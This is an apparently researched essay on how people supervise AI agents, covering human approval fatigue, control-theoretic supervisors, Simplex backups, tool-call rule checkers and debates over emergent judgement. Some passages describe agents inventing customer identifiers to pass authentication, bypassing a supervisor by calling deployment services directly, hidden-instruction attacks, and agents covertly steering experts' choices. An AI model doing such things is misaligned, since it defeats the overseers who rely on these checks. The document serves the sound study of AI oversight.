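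Davenport's worry is therefore better founded than his number, but the ban he proposes would rule out valuable work. In September 2026, for example, a swarm of about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Researchers at Google DeepMind, whom Davenport cites, hope that agents will monitor each other, but admit that nobody yet knows how to make them do so.

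When machines do interact, it is sometimes better to intervene later. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* deals with an operator who wants to send a robot swarm to a new goal. In many cases the swarm does better if the operator waits a while before giving the command. To time the command well, the operator has to understand how the whole swarm moves, which is a different skill from checking robots one by one.

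Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working. He sees this as an example of an old lesson from safety research, that automation changes the kind of work people do rather than simply reducing it.

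### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervising machines is so hard to do well. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rare and difficult cases to the operator, who has to keep watching for them.

An operator who no longer runs the process by hand gradually loses the skill. An operator who only watches must also work out what the process has just been doing, which they would already know if they had been controlling it. When the automation fails, probably because conditions are unusual, the operator has to take over just when the job needs the most skill, with little recent practice and an incomplete picture of what is going on. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Better automation makes it worse in one respect, because rarer failures give operators less practice.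 Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is a standard example. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude. They stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

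*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) recounts two experiments that show the decline in attention under calmer conditions. Around 1950, Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals got markedly worse within the first half hour. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants in a flight simulation an automated aid that occasionally failed to raise an alert. Those participants missed 41 per cent of the problems, while participants with no aid missed 3 per cent. Presumably the people with the aid had stopped checking the instruments.

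Bainbridge noticed another difficulty, which concerns judgement more than alertness. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can't verify its reasoning in real time. Bainbridge thought the operator could at most judge whether the decisions seemed acceptable at some more general level.

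### Does human review improve decisions?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding AI tended to help when people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the averages are weak evidence about current systems. The pattern still matters because AI has since become better than people at many more tasks.

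Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of human review. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

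An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It let through only 6 that a person stopped, so using both would have blocked 943.

Anthropic was arguing for moving its customers to the automated check. The testers' own files were not at risk, and people may well take more care with their own work. But low stakes can't explain why the testers got worse as the session went on, since the stakes were just as low at the beginning.

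Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's article of March 2026, and 97 per cent according to the one in August. These rates alone don't show that users approve without checking, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* concludes that people are good at judging plans, but a high rejection rate doesn't show that the rejected plans were bad. Plans may miss what the user wanted more often than single commands do.

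The same article describes *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments. This could be habit, or justified confidence in agents that had improved.

### Deciding without noticing who decided

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a problem that is harder to recognise than tired testers clicking "approve". Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to continue it. They had to make choices with two reasonable answers, such as whether to measure a farm's success by yield per hectare or yield relative to costs.

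KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes how researchers randomly picked an answer for the agent to favour in each choice. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that answer, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts chose the agent's answer 86 per cent of the time.

The analysts matched the agent 86 per cent of the time, but would have matched it only about half the time if it had had no influence. If they followed the agent in some cases and ignored it in the rest, matching it by chance in half of those, then the agent determined about 72 per cent of the choices. Yet KIberblick reports that only 15 per cent of the analysts' written reasons mentioned the agent, and *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reports that about half of the analysts surveyed rated the final recommendation as more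 their own than the AI's.

Both answers were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and an analyst with no strong view might sensibly take a colleague's suggestion. The result matters because the analysts had formal authority over every decision, with full power to refuse, yet most of the decisions followed a coin toss made by someone else. A diagram of a system can easily show who has formal authority, but having it doesn't guarantee that a person is the one exercising judgement.

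### The case for keeping decisions with people

None of this evidence refutes the main arguments for human decisions, because those arguments do not require people to be more accurate than machines.

A person can be held accountable when their decision harms somebody. They can explain it, apologise, pay compensation or lose their job, and a swarm can't do any of this in a way that would satisfy the victim. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists clear accountability among the advantages of having a central controller coordinate the agents.

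Human oversight can also become a way of finding someone to blame. Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms and argued in 2022 that such oversight can shift responsibility to the person who clicked "confirm". It is hardly fair to hold people responsible for commands they had two seconds to read, so the argument from accountability supports human approval only where the person has the time, information and authority to refuse.

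Legitimacy is a separate matter. Citizens can vote out a government that closes their hospital, even if the closure was sensible, but they cannot vote out a group of agents. UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham took a similar position on 30 November 2026, when he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and proposed an international compact that would include human oversight and independent checks.

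The most practical argument for human supervision is that people need a chance to correct mistakes, including kinds nobody foresaw. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. It would require the company's models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most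 high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The argument from correction is the most vulnerable to the evidence, since a reviewer who misses six out of seven dangerous commands corrects very little. That argument is stronger when people review fewer, larger things. A prototype built by He and colleagues displays a team's plan as a diagram of subtasks, which users can inspect and change before and during the work instead of judging only the final answer. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working infrastructure themselves, even when its automated check is on.

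The workload also becomes more manageable. If each of the 1,000 agents referred one decision a week to a person, and each decision took three minutes, reviewing them would take 50 hours a week, which two people could share. They would have time to read what they were approving, if something reliably picked out the right decisions to send them.

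## How a software supervisor restricts a system

A program can check every step an agent takes, including the thousands that no person has time to read, and its checks are as thorough after fifty prompts as at the start. But it can only apply rules that somebody has written down. Its power over the system is also limited, and the control theorists Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham worked out those limits in 1987. Their theory covers any system whose history is a list of separate events, such as a production line, and researchers now apply it to language-model agents.

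### Events that a supervisor can forbid

Ramadge and Wonham divide events into *controllable* ones, such as starting a machine, which the supervisor can forbid, and *uncontrollable* ones, such as the machine breaking down, which it can't. After each event, the supervisor determines which controllable events may come next, but it cannot make any of them happen. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) extends the theory to supervisors that can also force certain events. Such a supervisor could close a valve before a tank overflowed.

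Whether a supervisor can enforce a rule depends on what might happen after each permitted history. Let L(G) be the set of all event sequences that the system G can produce, K the sequences that the rule permits, and K̄ those sequences together with all their beginnings. If Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events, K is *controllable* when

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L(G) ⊆ K̄

Here K̄Σᵤ is the set of permitted beginnings, each followed by one uncontrollable event. The condition means that no uncontrollable event the system can actually produce may lead out of the permitted behaviour. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) says more informally that uncontrollable events must not be able to "push" the system outside K. If a rule fails this test, no supervisor can enforce it exactly as written, though a stricter version may work.

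### An order that has to wait

Suppose a purchasing agent drafts an order and sends it to a supplier, who then ships the goods. A manager can approve the order at any time after the agent drafts it, and the company requires approval before anything ships. The software supervisor can forbid the agent's own actions, drafting and sending, but it can't stop the supplier from shipping or control when the manager approves.

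The rule permits the history "draft, send" because nothing has shipped. But the supplier may ship next, and "draft, send, ship" breaks the rule, so the rule is not controllable. The manager might approve the order before the goods leave, but this isn't guaranteed.

To find a version that works, one starts from the forbidden state and reasons backwards.

| State | What can happen next without the supervisor's permission | Result |
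|---|---|---|
| Shipped, not approved | Nothing relevant | Forbidden by the rule |
| Sent, not approved | The supplier ships | Also forbidden, because it can lead to the state above |
| Drafted, not approved | The manager approves | Allowed, but the supervisor blocks sending |
| Drafted and approved | Nothing | Allowed, and the agent may send |
| Sent and approved | The supplier ships | Allowed |
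| Shipped and approved | Nothing | Allowed, and the job is finished |

The supervisor must therefore block sending until the manager approves, because sending is the last event it can block before the one the company cares about. The standard algorithm, which *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) reviews, repeats such removals until nothing changes, and also removes states from which the system can never finish. The result is the largest controllable part of the rule, so the supervisor forbids no more than it has to.

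*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) represents each approval as a mark that the action uses up, so the agent can never send more orders than the manager has approved. If the supervisor simply recorded that the manager had said yes, the agent could send the same order twice. The mark can also carry a digital fingerprint of the approved document, which prevents the agent from using it for a different one.

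### A release that no supervisor could make safe

Gu and Zhu's main example is an agent that releases software. It writes a patch, runs tests and a security scan, gets human approval and starts the rollout. An incident can freeze all releases at any moment, and nothing may go live during a freeze. But once a rollout has started, the deployment machinery completes it without further action by the agent. The incident and the completion are both uncontrollable, so a rollout that has started could go live during a freeze. A safe supervisor must therefore block every rollout, which makes the agent useless.

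Adding more rules would not help, so Gu and Zhu split the rollout into a staging step and a publishing step, and let the supervisor refuse the publishing step. In the new model, 30 of the 32 possible states are safe and the agent can deploy. The theory showed, before anyone ran the system, that the supervisor could not stop the original system at the point where it needed to. The purchasing company could make a similar change by having the supplier hold the goods until a second confirmation, which would let the agent safely send orders early.

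They also tested the supervisor against hidden instructions to deploy immediately, using a script in place of a language model and 10,000 simulated runs at each setting. They compared it with a classifier designed to recognise malicious instructions. About 15 per cent of runs with the classifier ended in an unauthorised deployment even without hidden instructions, because the script sometimes proposed deployment too early and there was nothing malicious to detect. With the supervisor there were no unauthorised deployments at any setting, but it refused about 1.5 harmless proposals per run. The script always carried on after a refusal, though, which a real agent might not do.

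In the classical theory, a forbidden event doesn't occur, but a language model receives an error message and may try again, and each attempt requires another call to the model. The supervisor that forbids the least is therefore not always the least disruptive. Suppose an agent that has run the tests but not the scan requests deployment 90 per cent of the time. The most permissive supervisor then causes about 4.4 extra refusals per run, whereas a stricter one that makes the agent run the scan first causes about 1.2. At 98 per cent, the figures are 24.4 and 1.2.

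### Events it cannot see

If the manager approves orders by telephone, the supervisor cannot distinguish "draft" from "draft, approve", so it must either allow some unapproved orders or block every order. Control theorists call a rule *observable* if this kind of ambiguity never affects which events the supervisor should forbid. According to *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026), a classical supervisor can produce exactly the permitted behaviour if and only if the rule is both controllable and observable.

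Gu and Zhu prove that their system is safe on the assumption that three kinds of failure do not occur. In the case of the release agent, the supervisor would go on approving releases if nobody reported an incident to it. The agent might also bypass the supervisor by calling the deployment service directly from a command line. Finally, the software that translates the agent's requests into formal events might record the deletion of the real database as the deletion of a test copy. Gu and Zhu consider this software the part most prone to error.

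### Rules that nobody thought to write

The ordering supervisor would let the agent email the company's customer list to the supplier, because nobody wrote a rule about customer lists. Asking a language model to write the rules helps only partly. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, had OpenAI's o1 model write safety rules for other agents, and its rules caught 87 per cent of risky code in cases it hadn't seen. Some rules failed because o1 copied its examples too closely. A rule to protect critical configuration files might cover only the files named in the examples. One rule for a household robot didn't cover the danger of heating a kettle full of wine, and another prevented spills by banning all pouring, including watering the plants.

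In *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and concluded that writing correct specifications is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25 to 34 per cent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Newer models may well do better, but even a small error matters because the supervisor will enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one.

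Some rules are clear to people but hard for a program to check. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) contrasts a cap on money transfers with a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. A program can add up transfers exactly, but any method of judging whether a message contains personal information makes mistakes. Even the best method possible with the available information can catch more violations only by blocking more harmless messages.

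Ray also proves that a supervisor that only checks actions in advance can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". When the agent pays, it has not yet broken the rule, and the supervisor can't reverse the payment afterwards. Blocking the payment would also stop agents that were going to confirm it. The supervisor can't make the agent send a confirmation, so it can only remind the agent or report the omission.

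### Ninety-five trillion combinations

The ordering example has seven states, counting the one before the agent drafts anything. Computing a supervisor by reasoning backwards means examining the states of the whole system, and each added part multiplies their number. Suppose each purchasing agent can be idle, drafting, waiting for approval, waiting for delivery or finished. One agent has 5 states, two agents have 25 combinations, and 20 agents have 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. A program that examined a million combinations a second would take three years to examine them all, or fifteen years if there were a twenty-first agent.

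Many combinations may never occur in practice, and some rules don't require anyone to list them. For example, a supervisor needs only a counter to enforce the rule that each order needs its own approval, however many agents there are. Engineers can also replace one large supervisor with many small ones that each enforce a single rule, but the rules may conflict. One rule might require the agent to contact a customer before giving a refund, while another forbids contact until the refund has gone through. Each rule is workable alone, but together they prevent all refunds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) checks its rules for such conflicts before using them.

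These shortcuts work best for rules about one agent or one shared quantity. They help less with a rule about what a large group may do together, because whether one agent's step is harmful can depend on what hundreds of others have done. The 1,200 OpenAI agents that built their own message board are an example of such a group.

### Supervising parts that organise themselves

A German-led research programme called *organic computing* took a looser approach from the early 2000s. Its founders wanted machines to organise themselves so that they would recover from disturbances, but also wanted people to be able to intervene. Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017), in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, call this aim "controlled self-organisation" and admit that it is somewhat contradictory. They want machines to have partial autonomy, and insist that the user must keep ultimate control.

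Richter, Mnif and colleagues (2006), in *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing*, proposed a design in which an observer and a controller supervise the self-organising parts. An expert first chooses what the observer should measure and predict, as *Toward Organic Computing Approach for Cybernetic Responsive Environment* (2016) explains. The observer condenses the measurements into a description of the current situation, which the controller uses to determine whether to intervene. The controller intervenes to keep performance within an acceptable range, or return it there quickly, and can otherwise leave the parts alone.

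When the supervisor intervenes, it can change the parts' settings or the connections between them. In the small warehouse that Alboraei and colleagues built, for example, an observer could measure how often the robots got in each other's way, and a controller could reduce the weight on urgency when crowding slowed deliveries. The robots would still choose their own carriers. *Addressing Challenges Beyond Classic Control with Organic Computing* (Kantert, Tomforde and Müller-Schloer, 2015) proposes that supervised systems also revise their own decision models while running.

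This avoids listing 95 trillion combinations, but it also gives up the guarantee that a forbidden state will never occur. Richter and colleagues want to control behaviour that is sometimes "completely unexpected", but the observer can detect only what somebody chose to measure. For example, an observer measuring the ants' walking speed would miss an ant mill, while one measuring the food reaching the nest would soon detect a problem.

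The observer's position also affects which problems it can detect. *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints* (2026) compares a single observer and controller for the whole system with a separate pair for each part. Each separate pair has no information about the other parts, so it can miss problems that arise only between parts. A hierarchical version keeps the separate pairs and adds another pair above them to watch the whole system.

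### A simple controller in reserve

In the *Simplex* architecture, the supervisor can replace the system's controller instead of just refusing its actions. Engineers first used the architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while the machines were running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor switches to the simple controller when the high-performance controller's actions may lead to danger, and can switch back once the system is safe and stable, according to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025).

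Suppose a learned controller drives a warehouse robot at up to 2 metres a second, and the trusted controller can only brake, at 1 metre per second squared. Stopping from full speed takes 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks. The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller when a full-speed robot is 2.2 metres from an obstacle, even though the learned controller might have steered around it. The monitor can't stop the robot instantly, just as the ordering supervisor can't prevent shipping, so both must intervene early.

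Simplex is attractive because engineers need to prove only that the trusted controller and the switch are safe. They don't need to understand how the learned controller acquired its abilities. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a variant called Black-Box Simplex, in which they don't even need access to the learned controller's internals. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) stresses that the backup should use a different method from the learned controller, because a second copy could fail in the same way.

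Simplex requires a safe backup. A warehouse robot can stop, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, so aerospace versions need a proper flight controller in reserve. For an agent that sends emails, the backup is usually to do nothing. This works for rules that forbid actions, but it is not safe for an agent that reorders a hospital's insulin.

Some engineering systems now combine language models with more capable backups. In *GURU* (2026), a set of rules stands between learned agents and validated tools, such as a collision-avoidance algorithm. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) uses a language model to set targets for a simulated distillation plant. Before a target takes effect, a program tests it by running a copy of the simulation 30 minutes ahead and checking nine constraints. The paper recommends using a conventional controller for routine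 regulation and the language model only when the plant needs a new plan.

### Rules for language-model agents

For most language-model agents, the supervisor is a program that checks each tool call before it runs. It need not be a language model, unlike an orchestrator that reviews other agents' work. Wang and colleagues write each rule as a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the program asks the user to confirm. Rules like this can limit human review to the few decisions that need it.

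The researchers tested such rules on an agent that controlled a household robot. Without rules, the agent carried out 79 per cent of the tasks likely to break something and 69 per cent of those likely to damage property. With rules, it carried out no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 59 to 54 per cent. The test favoured the rules, because the researchers had written them from descriptions of the risks being tested.

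Xiao and colleagues compared several ways of giving an agent the same rules. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 280 customer-service tasks, some permitted by the rules and some forbidden.

| | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | None |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
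| A program checking each call | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

Putting the rules in the instructions made the agent refuse too many legitimate requests, and the judging model refused far more of them. With a weaker version of Gemini, written instructions blocked only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, but the program still blocked 98 per cent. The program doesn't depend on where the agent's abilities come from or how good they are.

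Supervising tool calls works less well when the danger is not in the call itself. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that used hidden text to try to misdirect agents based on 22 models, and their rules reduced the success rate from 18 to 5.3 per cent. In 82 per cent of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent, and others influenced what it told the user.

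Such supervisors are still needed because newer models don't yet follow procedures reliably. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and agent software on tasks that require an agent to establish certain facts before taking consequential actions. The best combination, Claude-5 in Claude Code, handled 67 per cent of cases entirely correctly. Any error counted as a failure, so not all of the remaining third were premature actions.

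Experiments have produced different results on whether an agent can still finish its job after the supervisor blocks a call. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a program enforced rules such as "authenticate the customer before opening an order" on simulated shop and airline tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rose from 77 to 100 per cent, and the share of tasks it completed within the rules rose from 72 to 75 per cent. For GPT-5, compliance rose from 84 to 100 per cent and completion within the rules from 66 to 71 per cent.

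*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that, on the same family of tasks, a checker intervened in up to 94 per cent of runs, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks within the rules. After an intervention, they completed at most 21 per cent of tasks. The agents often invented customer identifiers to get past authentication. Checking also at least doubled the amount of text the models processed.

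The difference probably comes from the checkers and the models. Sah and colleagues used two small open models that each checked their own proposals, and their system accepted a proposal anyway after three failed attempts. Kamath and colleagues' program checked whether the authenticated customer owned the order, so an invented identifier would not have been enough to pass. When the program rejected a call, it had the model generate another. The models were also much stronger, and so better able to find a permitted way to finish the job.

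## Whether sound judgement can be expected to emerge

Checking every step takes time and can stop agents from finishing their work. Both problems would matter less if a system of many interacting parts developed sound judgement by itself. Abilities clearly emerge, but they can serve bad decisions as well as good ones.

### The argument from precedent

Advocates of emergence often start from history:

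1. Human minds, moral norms and markets arose from many interacting parts, and nobody designed them.
2. They often produce sound judgement.
3. AI systems made of many interacting parts resemble them in the ways that matter.
4. So we should expect sound judgement to emerge in such AI systems too.

The argument covers all three senses of judgement, since minds get facts right, norms condemn cruelty, and most people know when to ask for help. Its history is roughly correct, although people did design contract law and stock exchanges. But the history shows only that sound judgement *can* arise without a designer. The list of examples leaves out failures such as duelling and foot-binding, which nobody designed either, and markets in slaves. An estimate of how often undirected interaction leads to sound judgement would have to include them.

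The resemblance to AI is weak too. Brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years, during which most lineages died out. A newly connected group of fifty agents has no such history, and the company running it could not tolerate that many failures. Advocates might answer that language models inherit the results of that history by learning from human writing. That may be true, but then the judgement comes from the training data and not from the agents' interaction.

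Even if sound judgement can be expected to emerge, that is no reason to leave decisions unsupervised. A hospital can suspend a surgeon, for example, even though nobody designed the surgeon's mind.

### Cooperation without a central authority

Precedent would be stronger evidence if a mechanism explained it, and the best candidate comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. In *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, Axelrod (1981) asked when self-interested players will cooperate without an authority forcing them to. He used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would score more if they both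 cooperated than if they both defected.

Repeating the game changes the incentives. A program called *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over 200 rounds, two tit-for-tat players get 600 points each. A player who always defects gets 204 against tit-for-tat, which gets 199, and two constant defectors get 200 each. If a share p of the population plays tit-for-tat, the rest always defect, and players meet at random, the average scores are:

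tit-for-tat = 600p + 199(1 − p)

always defect = 204p + 200(1 − p)

Tit-for-tat does better once p is above 1/397. A few cooperators can therefore prosper among cheats, and cooperation spreads if other players copy whoever is doing well.

However, the players must expect to meet again. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability w. Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns 3/(1 − w) points on average and constant defection earns 5 + w/(1 − w), so cooperation does at least as well if w is 1/2 or more. Deterring a player who defects every other round requires w to be at least 2/3.

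Axelrod also held two computer tournaments, and tit-for-tat won both. Rapoport, Seale and Colman showed in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015) that its first win depended on the tournament's format. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five, whose winners played a final. Across all 756,756 possible groupings, tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of the tournaments and another program won 30 per cent. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2017) reports that tit-for-tat never won in 50,000 runs of a tournament with 176 strategies.

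Tit-for-tat also does poorly when players make mistakes, as *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) points out. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they then take turns defecting and average 2.5 points each per round instead of 3.

The case for cooperation in general is stronger than the case for tit-for-tat. Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, and nice programs won 99.7 per cent of the tournaments that Rapoport and colleagues reconstructed.

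This mechanism bears on only part of moral acceptability, because the points leave out effects on anyone who isn't playing. For example, two companies that keep prices high and answer each other's discounts with discounts are playing tit-for-tat at their customers' expense.

People often attribute cooperation in large groups to punishment. One difficulty, which Henrich and Boyd (2001) note, is that people who punish cheats are worse off than cooperators who don't. Even where punishment works, it needn't support anything good, as Boyd and Richerson (1992) indicate in their title, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. If people punish anyone who breaks a norm, and anyone who fails to punish, the norm can last whether it requires sharing food or fighting duels.

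### Debates inside a single model

More direct evidence comes from *reasoning models*, language models trained to write out their working before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models built from the same starting points. The models worked on 8,262 problems in subjects such as logic, mathematics and science. Another language model then counted signs of conversation in the working, such as questions with answers, changes of viewpoint and clashes between viewpoints.

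After adjustment for length, R1's working was about 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to show question-and-answer exchanges, and 21 points more likely to show changes of viewpoint. On a chemistry problem, the judging model identified five voices in R1's working, including a sceptical checker. Kim and colleagues call this pattern a "society of thought". Because counting the voices in a text is partly a matter of interpretation, they tested the judging model on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. It attributed 82 per cent of the words correctly with two speakers and 69 per cent with four.

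To test whether the conversation improves the answers, they identified a pattern of activity in a smaller model derived from R1 that is associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". They strengthened this pattern while the model attempted 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. One puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. Suppressing the pattern reduced accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

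The strengthened model also more often checked its results, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target. The researchers estimate that these habits account for about a fifth of the gain. They altered one pattern in one small model, so some of the remaining gain could have causes other than debate.

In a further experiment, they trained a small model on the same kind of puzzle, giving 0.9 of the reward for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58 per cent, and questions and clashes became more common although nobody had rewarded them. Models first trained on dialogues learned faster than those first trained on monologues about the same problems, getting 38 per cent of the puzzles right after 40 steps, compared with 28 per cent.

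The argument for emergence is that debate appeared and improved the answers even though nobody rewarded it, so useful habits of judgement can emerge from training that doesn't aim at them. That seems right for arithmetic puzzles, but the judgement in question is accuracy. Nobody measured whether the voices would refuse a harmful request, and a model could just as well hold an internal debate about how to deceive a customer.

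The voices also belong to one network that gives one answer, whereas separate agents have to combine theirs. Voting can help them do this, but conformity among them can make the combined answer worse. Two of the researchers, James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, have nevertheless joined Benjamin Bratton in arguing for decentralised cooperation among AI systems.

### Whether "emergent" predicts anything

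Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *The Futility of Emergence* that the word "emergence" explains nothing. He reasons that an explanation must rule something out, but everything larger than a quark arises from the interaction of smaller things, so calling intelligence emergent rules out nothing and allows no new predictions. He compares it to explaining a market crash by saying that it is not a quark. He doesn't mind the phrase "emerges from" if a specific model follows, as when chemists say that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms and can describe those interactions.

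The pseudonymous writer DragonGod disagrees in *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*. DragonGod thinks "emergent" is informative in the same way as "recursive", which narrows the search for an algorithm without telling anyone how to write it. On DragonGod's definition, if consciousness is an emergent property of the brain, no single neuron is conscious to any degree, so discovering a conscious neuron would refute the claim. One commenter objected that this definition also makes weighing more than a kilogram an emergent property of a brain, since no neuron weighs that much. In 2009 Yudkowsky had already complained that each defender of the word gives it a different meaning.

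DragonGod is right that the word "emergence" has content once somebody defines it. Bedau's definition excludes Fukś's rings of cells. But a definition doesn't help us forecast judgement in any of the three senses. If a group's judgement is emergent, we know that no member has it alone, but not whether it is sound. For example, the ants' short path and the ant mill are both emergent. A useful forecast needs a model like Axelrod's, which specifies the rules and the conditions under which cooperation fails.

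### A process yields what it selects for

In the reasoning experiment, debate became more common because it led to correct answers, which earned a reward. The argument from selection extends this to evolution, training and competition, which all strengthen whatever raises the score in use. No such score fully measures sound judgement, so these processes will produce sound judgement only to the extent that it raises the score.

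The ranking in Axelrod's earlier tournament depended heavily on the scoring method. Axelrod ranked the programs by total points. Rapoport and colleagues ranked the same programs by wins, as most sports tournaments do, counting how many opponents each had outscored. Tit-for-tat fell from first place to last, with no wins, because a program that only copies its opponent can never get ahead. The program with the most wins had come eleventh on points. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.10, although they were based on the same programs making the same moves.

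Ordinary scoring is particularly poor at encouraging restraint. Under the reward that Kim and colleagues used, a model that answers in the correct format gets 1 if it is right and 0.1 if it is wrong, and it also gets 0.1 for giving up in the correct format. The model therefore has no reason ever to admit that it doesn't know. A designer who wants restraint has to score giving up above a wrong answer. If a wrong answer lost a quarter of the points that a right one gains, and giving up scored zero, answering would raise the model's expected score only when it had more than a 20 per cent chance of being right.

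Advocates of emergence can reply that honesty and fairness are rewarded too, because others avoid cheats. This is often true when agents meet repeatedly and remember each other. But for an agent that exists for twenty minutes, w, the probability of meeting the same partner again, is close to zero. The argument from selection therefore shows that whether sound judgement emerges depends on what the process rewards, not that it won't emerge. In training, a designer chooses the reward, so any good judgement that results is partly designed.

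### Whether intelligence brings good goals with it

Perhaps a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is right, whatever its training had rewarded. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks we can't rely on this. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. One can set out the reasoning like this:

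1. Intelligence, in the relevant sense, is skill at finding means to an end.
2. That skill does not determine which end a system pursues.
3. So a highly intelligent system may have bad goals.

The conclusion is about moral acceptability. Such a system could still be extremely accurate, and would need to be in order to pursue its bad goals effectively.

The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) gives the example of complex goals, which might require a fairly complex mind. The thesis also concerns only what is possible. It refutes the claim that an intelligent system *must* be good, but it doesn't establish how often intelligent systems will be bad.

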